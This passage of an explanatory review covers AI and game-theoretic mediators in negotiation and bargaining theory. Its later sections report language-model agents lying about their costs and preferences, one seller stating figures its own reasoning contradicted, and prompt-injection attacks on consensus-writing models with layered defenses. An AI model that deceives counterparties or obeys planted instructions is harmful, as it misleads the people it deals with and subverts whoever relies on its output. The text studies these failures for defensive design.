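An all-or-nothing plan leads to bad outcomes when someone stays out, as GPT-4o often did. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant-booking platform. If one customer insists on choosing a restaurant, a punishing mediator sends everyone else to the same place, which spoils the evening for all of them.

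With a Pareto mediator, each party submits the action it would take by itself and states whether it delegates. The mediator calculates what everyone would get from these actions, then looks for alternatives that raise the delegators' total without leaving any delegator worse off. Parties that don't delegate carry out their own choice, and the mediator never punishes anyone.

If both players in a prisoner's dilemma delegate and submit "defect", each would get 1, so the mediator replaces their actions with mutual cooperation, which gives each 2. If only one player delegates, the actions stay the same. With two players, delegating an action never gives a player a lower payoff than taking it directly. But a careless delegator can still do badly. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the defector would get 3, and the mediator can't help the cooperator without making the defector worse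 off.

McAleer and colleagues compared the two mediators in simulations with agents that learned from experience. In games with random payoffs, the punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator when there were two players with two actions each, but fell behind as the number of players or actions grew. In another game, two agents gathered apples that grew only if someone cleaned a river. They learned to always delegate to the Pareto mediator but never learned to use the punishing one. Early in training, an agent that tried the punishing mediator usually found that the other agent had not delegated, and both did badly.

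The Pareto mediator also worked well with poor information. A simulation of bookings at 300 restaurants used Yelp reviews to predict what each diner would like. When the predictions matched the diners' true tastes, the mediator did almost as well as a planner that assigned everyone a table. When the diners had strong tastes that the predictions missed, it did much better than the planner, because diners could ignore the mediator and book for themselves.

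The comparison with punishment is somewhat unfair. The punishing mediator in these tests hurt outsiders as much as it could, regardless of how the delegators fared. The plan in Tewolde and colleagues' proof only returns to the old equilibrium, which is often much milder. The simulations are therefore good evidence against harsh punishment but weaker evidence against making cooperation conditional.

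### Mediators that learn a plan

With three or more parties, a mediator that never punishes can lead to free riding. Suppose three parties can each contribute one point, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1 point. If only two contribute, each of them gains 1/3 of a point and the third party gains 4/3. A Pareto mediator would contribute for any two delegators, since both gain from it, so the third party does better by staying out.

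Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem when they let a mediator learn its own plan. The mediator and the parties were neural networks that learned by trial and error, with no language model involved. A simple version of the mediator was trained to maximize the delegators' total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned the standard plan, and each player delegated about 96% of the time. In the three-party game, it contributed whenever two parties delegated, and the third free rode. Rewards reached 0.652 of the maximum, close to the 2/3 expected with one free rider among three.

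The mediator can solve this by contributing less reliably when someone stays out. If it contributes for two delegators only 75% of the time, the outsider expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The two delegators then expect 0.25 each instead of 0.33. This small loss removes the outsider's reason to stay out.

Ivanov and colleagues got the mediator to learn this by adding two constraints. A party that delegates should do at least as well as it would by acting for itself, and a party that acts for itself should do no better than it would by delegating. When training violates the first constraint, the mediator's objective gives more weight to the delegator that would do better by leaving. When training violates the second, the objective subtracts some of the outsider's reward. The constrained mediator learned to contribute for two delegators 77.4% of the time, close to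 the ideal 75%.

The table shows average rewards as a share of the maximum.

| Number of parties | No mediator | Mediator that maximizes delegators' total | Mediator with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The simple mediator was almost useless in the larger groups. Contributors gained overall only if at least six parties contributed, and too few parties delegated at the same time for the mediator to learn this.

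The length of the commitment matters too. In a game with two rounds, cooperation gave the first player −1 and the second player 4 in round one, and 2 each in round two. Mutual defection gave both players 0. The first player delegated in round one only 1.3% of the time when the players could decide separately in each round, but it delegated 99.1% of the time when a single decision covered both rounds, because −1 + 2 is better than 0. In a ten-round public goods game with three parties, extending the commitment from one round to ten raised the constrained mediator's score from 0.478 to 0.986. Even the simple mediator reached 0.963 with the longer commitment.

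A long commitment lets the mediator balance a loss in one round against a gain in another, much as a negotiator trades one issue for another. It also exposes a party to more risk if circumstances change, though they didn't change in these games. The games were simple enough for the researchers to know the best plan in advance, so it is uncertain how well a mediator would learn the best plan in a complicated market.

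### Sharing the gains

A mediator that acts for the parties and maximizes their total gains can propose a lopsided result, as Erdogan and colleagues' mediator did in the trading game. Ivanov and colleagues tested a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player could also sacrifice its own payoff, giving the first player 5 and itself nothing. The total of 5 was higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation, which gave each player 2. The simple mediator usually chose the sacrifice, and the second player almost never delegated to it because mutual defection would give that player 1.

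The constrained mediator learned to choose cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. The second player could then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, just enough to make delegating worthwhile. The first could expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, so the freedom to stay out protects a party from a loss but doesn't guarantee it a fair share.

In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) trained a mediator to help whoever gains least. The mediator only decides who moves first in each round and doesn't act for the parties. This can make the gains more equal when moving first is an advantage. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a movie and the other the ballet. Whoever chooses first picks their favorite and the other goes along, so taking turns choosing first evens out the gains.

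Turn-taking alone doesn't make leaders take the follower's reward into account. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower copies the leader. A cooperating leader gets 2 and the follower 1, while a defecting leader gets 3 and the follower −2. Over four rounds with alternating leaders, each player gets 6 if every leader cooperates but only 2 if every leader defects. The mediator keeps track of past rewards and lets fair leaders lead again, which gives them a reason to be fair. That reason disappears in the last round, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer points between the players at the end.

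The worst-off player did better with this mediator than with a fixed leader, alternating leaders or leaders chosen by vote. Results were as fair as possible in the game of chicken and nearly so in the prisoner's dilemma, with two and four players. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi assume that followers respond in a predictable, short-sighted way. The threatened transfer is also compulsory, which goes beyond acting for parties who have agreed to it.

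A mediator can be fair to every party and still harm people outside the game. In the traveler's dilemma, "full cooperation" means that both sellers charge $5 instead of $2. Mediation raised their average payoff from $2.19 to $4.00, but in a real market, customers would pay the higher price. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could support this kind of collusion. A marketplace could reduce the danger by letting a mediator carry out payments and deliveries but not set prices for competing sellers.

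## What a mediator can achieve when the parties may lie

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can act for the players without asking them anything, because everyone knows the payoffs. In a sale, the café and the restaurant each know only their own limit, so the mediator has to ask, and either side may lie to get a better price. Economists and political scientists have worked out what a mediator can still achieve when this happens, and their results apply to both people and language models.

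The results depend on how the parties treat the mediator. A naive party answers truthfully and takes the mediator's advice without considering whether it could gain by lying. A strategic party tells the mediator whatever best serves its interests.

### A mediator that proposes the midpoint

Suppose a seller's cost, c, and a buyer's value, v, are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own number. A mediator privately asks each party for its number. If the reported value is at least as high as the reported cost, the mediator proposes the price halfway between them. Otherwise the talks end.

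If both parties are naive, every worthwhile trade happens. For example, with c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the price is 0.5 and each side gains 0.1. Total gains average 1/6 over all possible pairs of c and v, including those for which trade would bring no gain.

A strategic seller may overstate its cost to raise the price. Against an honest buyer, a seller with a cost of 0.4 gains 0.09 on average by telling the truth. If it reports 0.6, it loses sales to buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.6 but gets a better price from the rest, and its average gain rises to 0.12. The buyer has the same reason to understate its value.

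Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analyzed this procedure as a game with sealed offers. When each side allows for the other's exaggeration, there is an equilibrium with these reports:

seller's report = 2c/3 + 1/4

buyer's report = 2v/3 + 1/12

The buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. With c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the seller reports about 0.52 and the buyer about 0.48, so the mediator finds no overlap and the parties lose a trade worth 0.2. Only 56% of worthwhile trades take place. The lost trades are the least valuable ones, so average total gains fall proportionally less than the number of trades, from 1/6 to 9/64, or 84% of the maximum.

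### What naivety costs

The table shows average gains under the midpoint procedure. In the middle row, the seller chooses its best report against an honest buyer.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Share of maximum total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Strategic | Naive | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Strategic | Strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |

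A naive buyer loses more than half of its gain when the seller becomes strategic, although total gains fall by only 11%. An experiment that measures only total gains would miss most of the harm to the buyer.

Lying thus creates a social dilemma, and both sides would gain on average by binding their agents to honesty. Companies are more likely to agree to this when they join a marketplace than when they already know their costs for a particular sale, because a seller that knows its cost is low may prefer the game with lies. A seller with a cost of 0 gains 0.250 on average when everyone is honest and 0.281 when everyone is strategic, while a seller with a cost of 0.4 gains 0.090 when everyone is honest and 0.061 when everyone is strategic.

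Honest agents also aren't enough if their users can mislead them. The café's owner could tell the agent that the limit is $800, and the agent would pass on the false figure in good faith.

### Making it safe to tell the truth

A mediator can remove the reason to lie by building the parties' exaggeration into its rule. Suppose it announces that it will propose a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 0.5)/3. This rule produces the same trades and prices as the strategic reports did. Because the rule already includes the exaggeration, a seller that still overstated its cost would lose more from missed trades than it gained from higher prices. The procedure is incentive compatible, which means neither party can gain by misreporting if the other is honest.

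The same method works for any bargaining procedure, however complicated. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain this result, called the revelation principle, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator can ask each party for its private information, work out what that party would have done in the equilibrium, and produce the same outcome. No party can gain by lying to this mediator. If it could, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if its information were different, and the original behavior would not have been an equilibrium.

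The principle requires the mediator to commit to its rule. Even if the parties honestly report 0.4 and 0.6, so that a price of 0.5 would suit both, the mediator must refuse to propose that price. If the parties expect it to break the rule in such cases, they will start exaggerating again. A language model instructed to be as helpful as possible might well break it. A developer could avoid this by using a fixed program, which both parties can inspect, to decide whether to propose a deal.

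The principle also assumes that the parties reach an equilibrium, and the procedure may have other equilibria besides the honest one. The principle does not create any gains that strategic bargaining could not already produce. It is mainly useful in proofs, because theorists can find out what any procedure can achieve with strategic parties by examining only procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

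### A limit on every mediator

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the principle to prove that strategic parties must sometimes miss a good trade. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer who trade a single indivisible object for money, under these conditions:

- Each party knows its own valuation, which is independent of the other's and could fall anywhere within a range.
- The two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
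- Both parties care only about their expected gain and are neutral toward risk.
- Either can refuse to take part once it knows its own valuation.
- No outsider puts money into the deal.

Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible procedure makes the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. By the revelation principle, no other procedure can do so in equilibrium either.

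The reason is that keeping both sides honest takes more money than the trades produce. Suppose a mediator arranges every worthwhile trade in the midpoint example. A seller with a cost of 0.50 could claim a cost of 0.51. It would then earn what a seller with that cost earns, plus 0.01 whenever it trades, so the mediator must let it earn at least as much by telling the truth. A seller with cost c trades with probability 1 − c, and adding up these small steps from a cost of 1 down to c shows that it must earn at least (1 − c)²/2. That averages 1/6 over all sellers. By the same reasoning, a buyer with value v must earn at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together, the two sides must earn an average of at least 1/3, but the trades produce only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay at least another 1/6.

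Without a subsidy, no procedure in this example can do better than arranging only the trades worth at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium already does this, so no mediator can achieve more than 84% of the possible gains from trade.

A more capable mediator can't escape this limit by asking better questions, because the theorem covers every possible set of questions and every way of using the answers. A more capable mediator can help when the losses have another cause, such as agents that accept loss-making prices or overlook a possible trade. It also helps if the mediator can learn the seller's cost from something the seller doesn't control, such as a supplier's invoices, because the cost is then no longer fully private. A skilled mediator might also infer private information from the way a party writes its messages, but only until the party learns to write them differently.

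A mediator that seeks a profit achieves less. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in the example, a broker who controls all trade between the two sides and maximizes its own profit arranges only trades worth at least 1/2. Total gains then fall to half of the maximum, and the broker keeps half of those gains. A company that runs the only mediator in a market and sets its charge deal by deal would therefore profit from blocking some trades that could benefit both sides.

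### Bargains that avoid the limit

The espresso negotiation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions if both sides know that the restaurant would take $700 and that the café's limit is either $800 or $1,000, because a trade is then certain to be worthwhile. A mediator could propose $750 without asking either side anything, so neither could lie to it. Both would accept if the only alternative were no deal.

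But the restaurant would reject the proposal if it could then go back to naming its own price. It gains only $50 at $750, and it can expect $150 from naming a final price of $1,000. A mediator's influence therefore depends partly on what happens after a party refuses its proposal.

Uncertainty about whether a trade is worthwhile doesn't always rule out full efficiency. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's valuation is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, they trade whenever a trade is worthwhile. This is possible because neither party's valuation can fall between its two possible values.

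Some parties don't yet know what a settlement is worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator that meets the parties separately and helps each gradually discover its value while proposing terms. They show that this mediator can always reach an efficient settlement, whereas one using a static procedure can't. This approach could suit people who haven't thought through a dispute, but it offers little to an AI agent whose instructions already state a limit.

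The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party whether or not it gets the object. Garratt and Pycia drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. A later version of their paper cites several proofs that the losses also disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A large marketplace of AI agents may therefore need a mediator less than two isolated parties do.

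### A mediator that knows only what the parties say

Theorists disagree about whether a mediator with no information of its own can help strategic parties at all. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) argue that such a mediator can't help when the parties' private information is about their own costs of fighting.

In their example, two countries are dividing territory worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.4. War would cost the first country 0.1 and the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, and only the second knows which. The first can safely demand 0.5 of the territory. If it demands 0.9, a country with low costs fights and one with high costs gives in, so the first country expects 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. So it makes the larger demand, and there is war half the time.

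Now a mediator asks the second country about its costs. If the mediator passes on the answer and the first country believes it, a country with high costs can keep 0.5 of the territory by claiming low costs, but only 0.1 by telling the truth. It lies to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to its opponent. If the mediator keeps the answer to itself, the country can safely be honest, but the first country learns nothing and still demands 0.9.

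Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result for bargaining in which either side can always choose war over a settlement. Whatever a mediator can achieve by exchanging messages and making recommendations, the parties can also achieve by talking directly. They can even reproduce a mediator's random choices by simultaneously announcing numbers between 0 and 1, adding them, and keeping the part after the decimal point. Neither side can bias the result if the other picks its number at random.

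The proof keeps the rules of bargaining fixed, so the mediator can't replace the first country's demand with a single proposal of its own, as the mediator in the sale did when it proposed $750. The result rules out gains from carrying messages, but a mediator might still help by changing the procedure.

Fey and Ramsay cite a study by Burcu Savun as evidence that mediators need information of their own. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no independent information and 39.7% for those with a lot. Savun measured information by a mediator's diplomatic, trade and alliance ties to the parties. These ties also give the mediator influence, so information may not explain the whole difference.

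#### Helping by withholding information

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reach the opposite conclusion for parties with private information about their strength. The mediator in their model also knows only what the parties tell it, but it helps by passing on only part of that information.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) gives a version with simple numbers. Two sides divide 100 points, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A fight reduces the total to 70. Equally matched sides then get 35 each, while a strong side gets all 70 against a weak one. The table compares the best plan for a mediator that may withhold information with the best plan for one whose proposals always reveal the other side's report.

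| Reports | Mediator that withholds | Mediator that reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 | 70–30 |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise the mediator quits | 50–50 with probability 1/5, otherwise the mediator quits |
| Chance of peace | 87.5% | 80% |

When the mediator doesn't reveal the opponent's strength, a strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal faces a strong opponent with probability 4/7 and a weak one with probability 3/7. It expects 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight for 70.

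Under the plan, a weak side also gains nothing on average by lying. If it admits its weakness, it gets an average of 43.75. If it claims to be strong, it does better against a weak opponent but risks a fight with a strong one that would leave it with nothing, so its average is again 43.75. A mediator that reveals the reports makes this lie more tempting, because a false claim of strength then always wins 70 from a weak opponent. That mediator must therefore quit more often when both sides claim to be strong.

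The best honest exchange in direct talks also produces peace 80% of the time, so the mediator's entire advantage in this example comes from withholding information. Hörner and colleagues also prove that their mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator would. An arbitrator would order a split of 62.5 to 37.5 between a strong side and a weak one. The mediator sometimes proposes 70 for the strong side and sometimes 50, for the same average of 62.5, and each proposal is acceptable when it is made.

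#### Why the two theories differ

In Fey and Ramsay's model, countries are uncertain about each other's costs of fighting. An opponent's costs affect which offers it will accept but not what the other side would get from a war, so hiding them doesn't make a settlement more attractive than fighting. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the opponent's strength directly changes what a fight is worth, so a mediator can keep a strong side negotiating by leaving it unsure how strong its opponent is. Both papers give this difference as the reason their results differ.

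The café's limit is like a cost of fighting, since it doesn't change what the machine is worth to the restaurant. Fey and Ramsay note that Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite had earlier found a similar result for sealed bids between two traders. A lawsuit is closer to Hörner and colleagues' model, because one side's private evidence affects what the other can expect from a trial. A mediator that keeps confidences may therefore do better than direct talks in a lawsuit, though not in an ordinary sale.

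Even then, the mediator must be willing to quit. When both sides say they are strong, each would prefer 50 to the 35 it expects from a fight, and a mediator that wants peace will be tempted to propose an even split. If it always did, weak sides would have no reason to admit their weakness. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

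#### The plan in practice

Casella and colleagues tested the plan on 144 people, most of them students. A computer mediated, following the plan exactly, with its rules on display throughout. In sessions where half of the players were strong, weak players were honest in 57% of their messages to the mediator, compared with 31% of their messages to each other. Yet peace was no more common with the mediator (55%) than in direct talks (57%).

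Weak players who lied made the mediator quit more often, and strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals. Part of the problem is that even if everyone reports honestly, a strong player with a 50–50 proposal expects 50 from fighting, the same as from accepting. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the strong player expects 50.3 from fighting, so a player who calculates correctly refuses. Casella and colleagues prove that any expected lying has this effect when withholding is part of the best plan. AI agents that calculate better than students would have the same problem unless they trusted one another's honesty completely.

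In theory, revealing the reports lowers the rate of peace by 7.5 percentage points, but it avoids this sudden collapse. It still does not guarantee success. In sessions where only a third of the players were strong, the best plan withheld nothing and should have produced peace 78% of the time. It produced peace 46% of the time, compared with 49% in direct talks.

### Why a biased mediator may be believed

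A mediator with information of its own still has to convince the parties that it is telling the truth. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality can make this harder.

Suppose the restaurant thinks the café's limit is equally likely to be $800 or $1,000, and a mediator has seen purchasing records that indicate the right figure 90% of the time. The restaurant will name one final price. If the mediator earns a flat $20 for every deal, it has a reason to say "$800" whatever the records show, because the café will always accept that price. The restaurant knows this, so it ignores the advice and asks for $1,000, and half of the negotiations fail.

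Suppose the mediator instead earns 10% of the restaurant's gain. When the records point to $1,000, it expects $27 from recommending that price and only $10 from recommending $800. When they point to $800, it does better by recommending $800. The restaurant can therefore believe it in both cases, and only 5% of negotiations fail. A mediator with too much bias would lose this trust. For example, if it earned money only from sales at $1,000, it would always recommend that price.

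Kydd's 2002 working paper illustrates the argument with the Kosovo war of 1999. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, that NATO might invade. Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe this warning because Russia was on Serbia's side. In 1982, Argentina's leaders dismissed a warning from the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathized with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to back down whether or not Britain would fight. The comparison gives the argument some support, but NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks, which also made the Russian warning easier to believe.

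A credible mediator can also do harm. If the restaurant initially thought there was a 75% chance that the café's limit was $800, it would ask $800 and always make a sale. A trusted mediator would persuade it to ask for more when the mediator's records wrongly pointed to $1,000, and 7.5% of negotiations would fail as a result. Kydd finds the same danger when a country would have made a large concession without advice.

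Other researchers doubt that bias is generally an advantage. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, combines a model with data on past conflicts and concludes that impartial mediators usually do better. In a later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. An AI mediator that handles thousands of negotiations could build such a reputation, provided someone checks its statements afterward.

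Fey and Ramsay point out that none of this helps if the mediator's information comes from the parties. A café with a limit of $1,000 would tell the mediator that its limit was $800 if the restaurant believed the mediator, and would be honest only if the restaurant didn't.

### Which benefits depend on honesty

Honesty matters most when a mediator uses the parties' exact values to divide the gains. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading game, a mediator that maximizes the Nash product proposes 4 X for 3 Y in the worked market. If B understates its preference for X by reporting values of 52 for X and 48 for Y instead of 60 and 40, the mediator proposes 4 X for 2 Y. B's true gain then rises from 120 to 160, A's falls from 230 to 140, and the total falls from 350 to 300.

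Asking for less information can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the mediator asks only which resource each agent prefers. If both prefer what the other mostly owns, it proposes swapping 4 X for 4 Y, and otherwise it proposes nothing. B gains 80 if it tells the truth and nothing if it lies. An agent that preferred what it already had would lose from the swap, so it would also tell the truth. This mediator achieves the maximum total gain of 400 with strategic parties, but A gains four times as much as B. To balance the gains, the mediator would have to ask how strongly each agent prefers one resource, which would give the agents a reason to lie again. Asking only which resource each agent prefers also misses trades between agents that prefer the same resource to different degrees.

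Erdogan and colleagues' results for a mediator with exact values therefore apply to naive parties. The mediator could have done much worse if it had relied on values reported by strategic parties.

Other benefits depend less on what the parties disclose. A mediator doesn't need to know anyone's limit to correct an arithmetic mistake, reword an insult or suggest an issue that nobody has raised. It can also hold a payment until the goods arrive, or act for parties whose payoffs everyone knows. And parties have no reason to lie when they only need to coordinate, for example on a delivery time that suits both.

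## How AI parties mislead a mediator

The theory of lying assumes that strategic parties find every lie that benefits them. Language models sometimes miss such lies, tell lies that hurt them, or misreport by accident. They can also hide instructions to the mediator in their own messages, a tactic that economists had no reason to consider.

### Lies that pay and lies that backfire

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether models lie about their preferences in procedures that match two sides of a market, such as job seekers and companies. Each job seeker privately submits a ranking of the companies, and a fixed rule then assigns job seekers to companies. The result is binding, so the procedure is closer to arbitration than mediation, but the agents face the same choice about whether to reveal their true preferences.

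Whether lying helps a party depends on the mediator's rule. Suppose a bakery, a hotel and a museum each have one job to fill. Dan and Eve both want the bakery most, then the hotel, then the museum. Finn wants the hotel most, then the bakery, then the museum. The bakery wants Finn most, then Dan, then Eve, while the hotel wants Eve most, then Finn, then Dan.

Under the Boston procedure, which that city once used for school admissions, every acceptance is final. In the first round the bakery takes Dan and the hotel takes Finn. Eve's second choice, the hotel, is already full, so she ends up at the museum. If she had falsely ranked the hotel first, it would have taken her instead of Finn.

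Under deferred acceptance, companies hold applicants only provisionally. The bakery still turns Eve down at first, but when she applies to the hotel, it drops Finn for her. Asking for her favorite first costs her nothing, so she has no reason to lie. (Finn then takes the bakery job from Dan, who goes to the museum.)

A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance finds applicants who blocked someone else from a place and then lost it themselves. Here Dan kept Eve out of the bakery and then lost the place to Finn. The procedure removes the bakery from Dan's list and starts again. This time Eve gets the bakery and Finn the hotel, while Dan still goes to the museum. But if Eve falsely ranks the hotel first, she never applies to the bakery, so Dan blocks nobody and the procedure has nothing to correct.

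| Procedure | Eve's job if she is honest | Eve's job if she ranks the hotel first |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Museum (third choice) | Hotel (second choice) |
| Deferred acceptance | Hotel (second choice) | Hotel (second choice) |
| Efficiency-adjusted | Bakery (first choice) | Hotel (second choice) |

In some other markets, a party can gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, but to find a lie that works it has to predict how the second run will go, which depends on everyone's rankings.

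Hoshino and colleagues' markets had five agents on each side, running on GPT-5.2 without reasoning or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made lying as easy as possible. In the two markets where a lie could pay under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, agents were honest 87% of the time under that procedure and 95% under deferred acceptance. People in an earlier experiment were honest about 70% and 55% of the time, respectively. The models lied less than people under both procedures, but unlike people, they lied more under the procedure where lying could pay.

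Honesty was much rarer under the Boston procedure, and agents who lied there tended to get better partners than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, few liars did better and many did worse. This second analysis was exploratory and compared each result with a market where nobody lies, so some liars may have been hurt by other agents' lies instead of their own.

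Models also lied when they had nothing to gain. Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a procedure in which no applicant can benefit from lying. GPT-5.2 lied more under several procedures when Hoshino and colleagues presented the market as a job market than when they presented it as admission to high schools or nurseries.

The agents' reasoning sometimes named the procedure and its best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. Some of their honesty may therefore come from textbooks in the training data, which would not help a mediator that uses an unfamiliar rule. Still, deferred acceptance, a fixed rule, did better than free negotiation. It produced a stable result, in which no two parties preferred each other to their assigned partners, in at least 86% of runs in every setting, compared with at most 60% when agents met random partners and negotiated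 freely.

Some misreports are plain errors. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which three bidders submitted sealed bids and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Bidders can't gain by misstating their value under this rule, because their own bid doesn't set the price they pay. When the item was worth 90 to it, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

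The right bidder won every time with both models because even a bid of 75 beat the runner-up. An observer who checked only the outcomes would therefore have missed the misreporting. Albayaydh and Zhao also put software between the agents to check each message against the auction's rules. Such software can reject a late bid, but it cannot detect that a bid of 75 is false.

### A false claim about cost

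Erdogan and colleagues recorded a lie in one of their price negotiations, which had no mediator. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the good at 26.6. Each knew only its own number, and they had six messages in total.

The buyer opened at 23.3. The seller said its cost was higher and asked for 45. The buyer raised its offer to 25. In its private reasoning, the seller worked out that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6 but decided to push for more. It told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer concluded privately that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25, and made a final offer of 26. The seller said this was also below its cost and rejected it. A deal at 26 would have earned the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

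Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't establish that the seller intended to deceive or that the false claim changed the buyer's behavior. The seller's private reasoning did contain the right figure just before it gave the wrong one. But a skillful liar would have accepted the last offer, since refusing it earned the seller nothing. The seller may have started to treat its own earlier messages as facts.

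The same lie would have prevented a deal under a mediator that proposes the midpoint between the two reports. If both sides had reported honestly, the mediator would have proposed 24.5 and each side would have gained 2.1. If the seller had claimed a cost of 27, the mediator would have found no overlap and ended the talks.

Parties can also mislead without giving a false number. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent knew both sides' exact values, so it could object, and it got a more even deal. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted $1.29 but presented $1.95 as a fair price. A mediator would need independent information to challenge such claims, because if it relied on the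 parties' own reports, it would have nothing to check them against.

Many agents may still be too unskilled to exploit a mediator consistently. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Opening offers are therefore a weak point for mediators too, because a party can gain by starting with an extreme demand if the mediator looks for a compromise between the first two.

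### Instructions hidden in what parties write

A language model reads its instructions and the parties' messages as one stream of text, so a party can try to give the mediator orders. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this on systems that write consensus statements. The opinions came from the UK experiments with the Habermas Machine, but seven small or inexpensive models wrote the statements instead of the machine. In each test, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one participant's opinion with text meant to redirect the model. A classifier then checked whether this changed which side the statement took, if any.

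Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. When the text was meant to produce support for a policy, 79.2% of neutral statements became supportive, compared with 58% of opposing ones.

Gudiño-Rosero tested defenses on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, adding one layer at a time.

| Defense | Statements that changed stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model finds and deletes suspicious contributions | 47.7% |
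| The system also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The writing model also learns to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still changed stance. The hidden text's instructions therefore probably explain only part of the original 57.9%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that is bad at counting how many opinions fall on each side, and each attack also removed a real opinion, which can tip an evenly divided group. Results with other defenses support this explanation. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions left the rate at 46% to 47%, while giving it a calculator to tally the stances reduced it to 29.6%.

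Even when nobody had attacked, the full defense changed the stance of about 15% of statements. It may also become less effective over time. Gudiño-Rosero warns that once a detector is public, attackers can study it and write texts that it misses.

These tests covered only the first draft of a statement. With the full Habermas Machine, members could reject a draft that misrepresented them, and negotiators can likewise refuse a proposal. Negotiators have less protection against an attack that makes the mediator reveal a party's secret limit, because that party may never see the message that reveals it.

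Negotiating agents have already used this kind of attack on each other. In an early analysis of about 120,000 negotiations from the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent that got its opponents to disclose their positions claimed more value than any other, but opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the field. The analysis doesn't include how often the tactic worked. Walsh notes that people would probably see such a request as inappropriate, whereas language models are built to follow instructions.

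The competition's overall winner included safeguards against revealing its strategy. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. It also planned carefully before making offers, so the safeguards may have contributed little to its success.

A mediator is a more valuable target than either negotiator because it may have been given both sides' limits. A developer could reduce the risk of a leak by using separate models to interview the café and the restaurant, and a simple program to compare their figures. The model talking to the restaurant could not reveal the café's limit, because it would never have received that figure.

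### Whether the mediator takes sides

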